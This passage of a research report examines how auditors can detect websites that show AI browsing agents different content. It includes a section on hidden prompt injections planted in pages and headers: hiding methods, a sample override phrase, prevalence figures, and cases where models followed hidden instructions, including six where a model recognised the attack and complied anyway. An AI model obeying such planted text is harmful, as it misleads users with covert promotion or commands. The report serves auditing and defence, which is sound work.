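For the hotel site, an auditor could create three accounts with equal histories, let the agent use one, and have two people use the others. Suppose that over 100 searches, the agent's lowest price differs from the first person's 30 times, while the two people's prices differ 22 times. Chance could easily produce that gap of 8 percentage points in a test this small. The auditor would need more searches and should rotate the accounts between the agent and the people, in case the site had assigned one account to a pricing experiment.

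The histories also stop being equal as soon as the agent makes a choice of its own. Browser Use, an agent that Sakib and colleagues tested, had instructions to dismiss anything blocking the page. Over 445 sites, it explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once. In the ten seconds after a confirmed consent click, pages loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click. The person using the matching account has to copy the agent's choices, because if they reject cookies that the agent accepted, a later price difference could come from tracking and have nothing to do with the agent.

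Matched accounts can show that a site treats agents differently in general, but not what this user's account should have displayed. The design with two new accounts wouldn't show that either, because it couldn't separate the user's personalisation from any cloaking.

A simpler check is for the user to take over from the agent and reload the page by hand, keeping the same account, cookies and basket. A changed price is a reason to investigate, though hotel prices also change for other reasons. The check is less informative if the price stays the same, because the site may have marked the session as an agent's and kept treating it that way after the user took over.

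### Pages reserved for verified agents

An outside auditor can't directly fetch a page that a site serves only to requests that come from a vendor's published IP addresses or carry the vendor's signature. This mainly affects agents that run on the vendor's servers. If an agent runs on its user's computer and doesn't sign its requests, anyone who installs it can see the pages it receives.

When an agent runs on the vendor's servers, an outside auditor can ask the product to open a page, as Chen and colleagues did with Anthropic's fetcher. This works well for detecting refusals because the auditor only needs to know whether the page arrived. Checking the text is harder because a chatbot usually answers from the page instead of showing the server's original response. If a paragraph is missing, either the site or the model may have left it out. The auditor could estimate how much the model leaves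 out by asking it to open pages on the auditor's own server, where the full text is known.

The vendor can see the original response. Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search engines also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text found only in the agent's copy. That would catch an advertisement like the ones *Time* served to AI clients, but it would miss a warning or review left out of the agent's copy, so the vendor should also flag text found only in the browser's copy. Even then, the public would learn of the cloaking only if the vendor chose to report it.

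### Pages served once or rarely

An auditor who investigates a suspicious answer usually arrives after the agent has left. If the site alters the page on only some visits, a later fetch may get the normal version. Let *p* be the share of agent visits on which the site alters the page, and *n* the number of re-fetches. If the visits are independent, the chance of seeing the altered page at least once is

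1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a site alters one visit in 20 and an auditor fetches the page once a day for two weeks, the chance of catching at least one altered page is 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 51%. Reaching 95% takes 59 fetches.

| Share of agent visits altered | Chance of detection in 14 re-fetches | Re-fetches needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 59 |
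| 1 in 100 | 13% | 299 |

These figures assume that the site classifies every re-fetch as coming from the agent. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching the one-in-20 site in 14 attempts falls to 30%, and the auditor needs 119 attempts for a 95% chance. If the site never classifies a re-fetch as the agent's, no number of attempts will catch it.

The visits may not be independent either. Some cloaking software shows its hidden page only on the first visit from an address in 24 hours. A site might also choose a version for each account or cookie and keep serving it, so 59 fetches with one account would amount to a single attempt. Using many addresses and fresh accounts avoids this, but it is expensive and moves the test further from the original user's session. Repeated fetching can also lead a site to block the visitor. During the study by Ulloa and colleagues, the German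 news site spiegel.de began blocking one of their two scraping programs.

More attempts also produce more false alarms. PARALLAX flagged 0.9% of sites in its control fetch. If each comparison had that chance of a false alarm, 59 independent comparisons would have a 41% chance of producing at least one. The auditor would have to save the copies and read any that differed.

Many sites could be altering their pages only occasionally, even though 90% of the alterations PARALLAX found under AI names recurred on a re-fetch four to five days later. Chen and colleagues re-fetched only pages they had already flagged, and a single fetch mostly finds sites that alter pages all the time. If 100 sites always altered the page and another 100 did so on one visit in 20, the first fetch would flag about 105 of them, and about 100 of those would show the alteration again. The recurrence rate would be 95%,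 even though half the sites altered their pages only rarely.

Ulloa and colleagues found that fetching news articles sooner brought them only slightly closer to the reader's copy. They fetched one set of articles immediately and again after 30, 60 and 90 days. The average difference from the reader's copy was 46.6% at first, 52.1% after 30 days and 53.1% after 90 days. For these articles, fetching outside the reader's browser mattered far more than waiting three months. Prices and search results presumably change much faster than published news articles, so delay would matter more for the hotel search.

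### Survey rates and a single visit

PARALLAX found that 4.6% of popular sites altered a page for visitors using the name ChatGPT-User. The hotel customer can't tell from this survey what one agent saw on one afternoon, because a site may have treated that visit differently from the survey's visits, whether or not the survey flagged the site.

Two groups of visitors can also have similar rates but encounter different things. By one broad measure, Sakib and colleagues recorded browser fingerprinting on 21% of the agents' pages and 20% to 23% of people's. Yet scripts requested graphics hardware details from people's browsers on 17% to 20% of pages, and from the agents' browsers on at most 0.5%. Other techniques, more common on the agents' pages, made up the difference. Zeber and colleagues found similar fingerprinting rates for their crawler and for people, but for most techniques only 30%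 to 40% of the domains supplying the scripts were the same. Settling a dispute about one answer therefore requires evidence from the visit itself, such as a recording of the agent's session.

Surveys are still useful for finding sites that cloak consistently. For example, almost any survey that included *Time* would have detected the site's agent version. A survey can also help an auditor choose where to run slower tests with real agents and matched accounts.

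Surveys could plausibly deter sites from showing agents different content, but there is little evidence that they do. Perplexity blocked *Time*'s advertisements after a news report, which suggests that exposure can have consequences, but no survey had prompted that report. Chen and colleagues plan to disguise the names of affected sites in the published data, which protects those sites from public embarrassment. Surveys also put little pressure on sites that alter pages only for verified agents or late in a logged-in session, because a survey is unlikely to reach those pages.

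## How can an auditor establish what the agent actually read?

To establish what an agent read on one visit, an auditor needs a record of that visit that includes more than the server's response, because software between the server and the language model may add, drop or rearrange text before the model receives it. Suppose an agent's answer leaves out a hotel's resort fee. This is cloaking only if the site withheld the fee from the agent. The agent's software may have cut the fee instead, or the model may have read it and omitted it from the answer.

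### From the response to the model's input

Consider an invented hotel page that the server sends to every visitor in the same form. On its way to the model it can pass through six stages:

1. *Response.* The server sends headers and HTML. The HTML describes the rooms and gives a resort fee of $35 a night in small print at the bottom. It also contains a line in white letters on a white background, asking AI assistants to recommend this hotel first.
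2. *Page after scripts.* A browser runs the page's scripts, one of which fetches a notice that the pool is closed until March. An agent that doesn't run scripts never gets the notice.
3. *Screenshot or accessibility tree.* Some browsing agents give the model a picture of the page. The white line vanishes at this point, and so does the fee if it lies below the edge of the picture. A banner image with the words "Adults only" becomes readable for the first time. Other agents use the accessibility tree, a structured list of text, links and buttons that browsers build for screen readers. It holds the banner's written description, if the site supplied one, but not the words in the picture.
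4. *Extraction.* A program converts the page to plain text or Markdown. It may discard the small print as a footer. The white line, now without its colour, may come out looking like any other sentence.
5. *Truncation or summary.* If the text is too long, the software may cut off the end, pick out passages that match the user's question, or have another model write a summary. A fee at the bottom of the page is easily lost here.
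6. *Model's input.* The software combines what is left with the user's question and its own instructions. This is what the model actually reads.

Most agents skip some of these stages. A simple fetcher goes straight from the response to extraction, while an agent that works from screenshots needs no extraction. Two agents can therefore read different content from identical responses. The fetcher might pick up the request to recommend the hotel but miss the pool notice, while the screenshot agent might pick up the notice but miss the request.

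The format also affects what a model does with a hidden instruction. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, had 13 language models summarise 100 real web pages, each containing a different instruction to AI systems. Every model got every page in four formats, and the researchers read all 5,200 results.

| Format | Model followed the instruction | Model produced no usable answer |
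|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues think plain text did worst because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, such as its colour or its position in a comment. The failures in the last column occurred because the page was longer than the model could process. They explain little of the gap between plain text and HTML, because the HTML rate is still just 1.4% when we count only the runs that produced an answer.

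The smallest models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text. That figure may be too low, because conversion to plain text drops headers and comments, so some of the 100 instructions presumably never reached the model. Closed-source models pointed out the instruction in about a quarter of their runs. In six cases, a model identified the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway.

The experiment tested summaries of single pages, not complete agents with their own safeguards. It still gives an auditor a reason to record the exact format the model received, because the same words can have different effects in different formats.

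### Text that everyone receives but only machines read

Comparing an agent's copy with a browser's copy can't reveal the hotel's white line, because both copies contain it. This is usually the case. Of the 77 sites where Chen and colleagues found typical agent-directed wording, 76 also sent it to browsers.

An auditor can find hidden text in a single copy by checking whether a browser would display it. PARALLAX does this by computing each element's styling, which reveals text that is transparent, has a font size of zero or sits off the screen.

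Khodayari and colleagues looked for hidden instructions on a much larger scale. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches, partly in groups, to remove tutorials and news articles about such attacks. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, all from 285 hosts. Further cases from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers, raised the total to 15,387.

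About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata for search engines and HTTP headers. Headers alone held 7,887 of them, mostly in invented fields named X-AI or X-LLM. An agent whose software passes it only the text of a page would not read those.

The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded these pages in January 2026, they still found 2,939 of the instructions and classed 92% of those as hidden. The common methods were text in nearly the same colour as its background, tiny letters, and other elements placed on top. The 92% is probably somewhat high, because their colour test counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1 as hidden. That ratio is the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text, and many people can read text a little below it.

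Most of the instructions would do little to mislead a user without the user noticing. More than half (8,469) were commands to produce garbage, such as a string of random numbers. About 4,100 were objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a certain word. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate, or called for a good review. These matter most to someone relying on an agent's answer, because the result could look like an ordinary recommendation.

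The instructions also tend to stay in place. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. An auditor can therefore often still find such text after the agent's visit, either on the page or in an archive.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl. Google first searched for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage fitted the page around it, and finally had people check the results. Most of the initial phrase matches were educational material about such attacks. The rest included pranks, promotion and requests to add context to summaries. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading. Google reports that malicious instructions, such as commands to delete the user's files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives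 no totals, so this could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Common Crawl stores only what its own crawler received, so neither scan could find text that a site sends only to particular AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Both scans also relied on known phrases, so they would have missed the hotel's line of white text if it had addressed no one and only stated falsely that the hotel won an award.

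### Comparing what people and programs perceive

A test that ignores the wording could catch the false award. *Eyes of a Human, Eyes of a Program* (Corbetta, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2014) compared the text people see on 149,700 pages with the text simple programs can extract from them. The aim was to find frauds that hid their message from security software.

A modified Firefox browser saved everything the servers sent, as well as the finished page. The system then looked for each word of the finished page in the data from the servers. Text normally arrives over the network exactly as it appears on the screen, so if a word was missing from that data, the page's author had probably scrambled it and used a script to restore it.

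The system flagged 262 pages. Corbetta and colleagues reviewed them by hand and judged 199 malicious, 56 harmless and 7 questionable. The malicious pages included fake virus warnings and pages that attacked the browser. Some of the harmless pages scrambled a few similar words, usually for search engine optimisation. Only 58 of the flagged pages came from the home pages of the 81,000 most popular sites.

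These numbers do not measure how often a simple program misses text. The system also counted data downloaded by a script as a source, so it did not flag pages whose scripts fetched plain text and inserted it, and it would not have flagged the hotel's pool notice. An agent that runs no scripts would miss text on many more pages than the 262.

The same team also searched for fake security badges, images that falsely suggest a trusted company has checked a site. They found about 400 rogue pharmacy pages this way, with no false positives. A program that reads only text would miss such a badge, but an agent that works from screenshots might treat it as real.

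An auditor can check for hidden instructions by looking for each passage of the model's input in the text that a browser displays. This reverses the 2014 test for scrambled text, which looked for words that people see and programs miss. The white line would have no match, whatever its wording. Running the test in both directions would also reveal that the resort fee was missing from the model's input. Legitimate pages would cause some false alarms, because they contain image descriptions for blind users and answers that open only on a click. The test also needs the original wording, so it works poorly if a model has summarised the page first.

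### Recording the session

To establish what the agent read, an auditor needs the model's input, which only the agent's own software can save. A useful log would hold each server response with its headers, the page after scripts had run, any screenshot, and the exact text or image sent to the model, with the time of each. A browsing agent would have to save these again whenever a click changed the page.

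With such a log, the auditor can trace the missing resort fee. If it appears in the model's input but not in the answer, the model left it out. If it appears in the page after scripts ran but not in the input, the agent's software dropped it. If it appears in neither the server's responses nor the finished page, the site didn't send it on that visit. To call this cloaking, the auditor would still have to show that the site would have sent the fee to a person.

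Logging the text of each page takes a manageable amount of storage. The *Time* article that Schmalbach tested took 303 kilobytes as HTML and 13 as Markdown. If a chatbot read 40 pages of that size for one answer, the log would need about 12 megabytes for the HTML or half a megabyte for the Markdown, before compression. Screenshots would add more. A vendor could save space by deleting the full copies after a few weeks and keeping a *hash* of each, a short code that changes if any part of the content changes. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that a copy saved elsewhere was unaltered, but could not rebuild the page from it.

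Privacy is a harder problem because, when an agent works inside a user's account, the responses may contain bank balances or private messages, and the headers may contain cookies that would let a thief take over the session. A vendor that kept complete logs for millions of users would be an obvious target. It would be safer to store the log on the user's computer, remove the cookies, and let the user decide whether to share it with an auditor.

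A site can't edit the log, but it can exploit gaps in it. If the software saves only the first response, the log won't contain a sentence that a script adds later. If the software saves the finished page a second after the agent reads it, the script may already have removed the sentence. Saving the model's input at the moment of use closes both gaps.

### A second copy from the vendor

A log records only what the agent received, so the auditor also needs the page that a person would have received. Chen and colleagues advise AI search engines to also fetch pages as a browser, which would provide this second copy within seconds.

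Fetching every page a second time would at least double the vendor's requests, and measuring how much the page varies between fetches takes a third. The vendor could make fewer requests by checking only a sample of visits. If agents read a page 1,000 times a day and the vendor checked one visit in 100, it would make about ten checks a day, enough to catch a site that always alters the page but not one that does so for a single user. The vendor also has to leave the user's cookies out of the extra request, which limits the method to public pages, and a site can defeat it by recognising the vendor's network.

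### Reports from people's browsers

An auditor can avoid the problem of the vendor's network by using a real person's browser. Long before AI agents, inventors and researchers designed systems around this idea to catch sites that deceived search engines.

Najork's *System and method for identifying cloaked web servers* describes the earliest of them, a browser toolbar. In the patent, the search engine chooses which pages to check, although Wu and Davison summarise the toolbar as reporting the pages that users saw. The search engine adds a page's address to its reply to a search, in a part that ordinary browsers ignore. The toolbar fetches that page in the background, reduces it to a few numerical features and sends these back for comparison with the crawler's copy. In the patent's example, each page has eight features, and two pages count as very similar if at least six match.

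This design reveals little about the user's reading, because the web address may have nothing to do with the search, and the features are much smaller than the page. But the user's computer makes visits the user never asked for, and the site will record the user's network address. A site could also escape detection by altering its page only for people who click on a search result, if the background request doesn't imitate a click.

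Duan, Wang and Lee (2017), in *Cloaker Catcher*, moved the comparison into the browser. Their system consists of a Chrome extension and a server, and it works as follows:

1. When the user clicks on a Google result or advertisement, the extension checks the address against lists of known good and bad sites and of sites the user has visited before.
2. If the address is on none of them, the extension sends it to the server.
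3. The server returns a small model of the page, built from several copies fetched as a crawler. If it has no model yet, it starts fetching the page once an hour, five times in all, so the first visitor gets no verdict.
4. The extension reduces the user's page to two 64-bit signatures, one for its visible text and one for its HTML tags. Similar pages have signatures that differ in few bits.
5. It compares these with the model and flags the page if they differ too much.

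For the text, the page is suspicious if

d > μ + 15 + 2.1 × σ,

where d is the number of bits by which the user's signature differs from the centre of the crawler's copies. The mean μ and standard deviation σ describe how much those copies differ from one another. If μ is 2 and σ is 1, the limit is 19.1 bits. Two unrelated pages would differ in about 32. If a page has several normal versions, it has to fail the test against each of them.

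On 6,503 labelled pages, the system caught 97.1% of the cloaked ones and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. The calculation added about a tenth of a second to a visit, not counting the time to contact the server. But Duan and colleagues fetched both versions of these pages with automated browsers, so the figures don't show how well the extension works in ordinary people's browsers.

The 15-bit allowance also makes the method too coarse to catch many of the changes an agent's user would worry about. Even on a page that otherwise never changes, roughly a quarter of the words and short phrases could differ before the text test detected it. The test would probably catch SPLX's replaced biography of Zerphina Quortane, but not one added recommendation or a missing fee.

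Cloaker Catcher keeps page content more private than a central log would, because the comparison happens on the user's computer. The server still learns the address of every page it checks. Duan and colleagues mentioned disguising the addresses by sending them in batches, but did not build this. A site could evade detection by showing an uncloaked page on the first visit and cloaking later, because the extension trusts any site the user has visited before.

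In their 2016 study of cloaking software, Invernizzi and colleagues proposed two similar designs. In one, the search engine attaches a digest, a compact summary of the page, to each link in its results. The browser compares the digest with the page that opens and warns the user if they differ substantially. The browser sends nothing out unless the page looks suspicious. However, a news page may change after the search engine makes the digest, which would cause false warnings.

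In the other approach, the browser anonymously sends its own digest to the search engine, which can fetch the page again before deciding. This avoids the problem of old digests, but dishonest users could send false ones to have a competitor's site removed. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested limiting how often each user can report and going by the majority of reports. A rarely visited page may have too few reports for the majority to be reliable.

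The first design would suit AI answers well. A chatbot could attach a digest of the content it received to each source link, and the user's browser could compare that digest with the page that opens. The agent's user could then notice a mismatch, as search engine users always could. This would work only when people clicked on the sources, and the digest would have to capture much finer detail than Cloaker Catcher's to detect a missing fee.

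### Convincing someone who doubts the log

Suppose the log shows that the hotel's server sent the agent a page without the resort fee. The hotel can answer that someone edited the log, and the auditor can't disprove this with an ordinary log. TLS encryption doesn't help either, because the server never signs the page itself. During the handshake, the server proves its identity and agrees on secret keys with the client. Each piece of data then carries a check code made with a key that both sides hold. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the client can therefore change the page afterwards and compute a new code that looks just as valid.

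TLSNotary is open-source software that tries to fix this by bringing another party, the verifier, into the connection:

1. The client and the verifier set up the connection to the site together, so that each holds only part of the secret keys.
2. They encrypt the request and check the response through *multi-party computation*, a technique for calculating a joint result without revealing each side's secrets. The client alone sends and receives the data.
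3. The client commits itself cryptographically to the record of the session. It couldn't have forged the response, because it never had the whole key for the check codes.
4. The client shows the verifier all of the record or selected parts, and can keep cookies and private details hidden.

Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* that the site needs no new software to support the protocol. If the person who needs convincing can't take part live, a notary can act as the second party and issue a signed statement for later use. The notary handles only encrypted data.

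TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) warns that a proof convinces only people who trust the verifier that witnessed the session, which here is the notary. If OpenAI ran both the agent and the notary, the hotel would have no more reason to believe the result than to believe an ordinary log. Even an independent notary could confirm only what the server sent on that connection. To show that the site cloaked, an auditor would need a second notarised session from an ordinary person's connection at about the same time. Neither session would show what the agent's software passed to the model.

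Notarising every page is also impractical. In the same list of questions, TLSNotary forecast that, after an upgrade planned for 2025, a client would have to upload 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes per kilobyte sent and 40 kilobytes per kilobyte received. For a one-kilobyte request and a 303-kilobyte page like *Time*'s, that comes to about 47 megabytes. If an agent read forty such pages in separate sessions to produce a single answer, the client would have to upload nearly two gigabytes.

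TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports benchmark sessions of 14.9 seconds on a cable connection and 4.0 seconds on fibre. TLSNotary has since released a faster version, Beta 1, but is still working toward general availability.

A newer proxy mode is about ten times faster, according to TLSNotary (2026). The verifier relays the connection, so the site sees the verifier's network address instead of the client's. That is a serious drawback here, because a site that alters pages only for ChatGPT's published addresses would serve the verifier the unaltered page. The slower mode connects from the client's own address.

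A site might recognise the slower mode too. TLSNotary acknowledges that the timing of its messages may look unusual, and it tells users to request uncompressed pages and have the server close the connection after each response, which browsers don't normally do. It supports only TLS 1.2, while current browsers offer TLS 1.3. A site that examines handshakes could probably pick out notarised visits and send them the page it shows human users.

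PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops TLSNotary, lists its work on TLS 1.3 support as paused, with a production-ready version planned for the second half of 2026. IPTF, another Ethereum group, reports that tools of this kind support either TLS 1.2 or a limited part of TLS 1.3.

A faster alternative is to use a processor with a protected area that can certify which program ran inside it. TLSNotary reports that Peer, a payment service, cut the time for its checks from about 30 seconds to under one by moving them to such hardware on Amazon's cloud. Users then have to trust the hardware and the company that vouches for it, and TLSNotary, which competes with this approach, argues that this weakens their privacy. If an agent's vendor also ran the extraction and truncation software in the protected area, the certificate could in principle cover the text that went to the model, which a notarised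 connection can't do.
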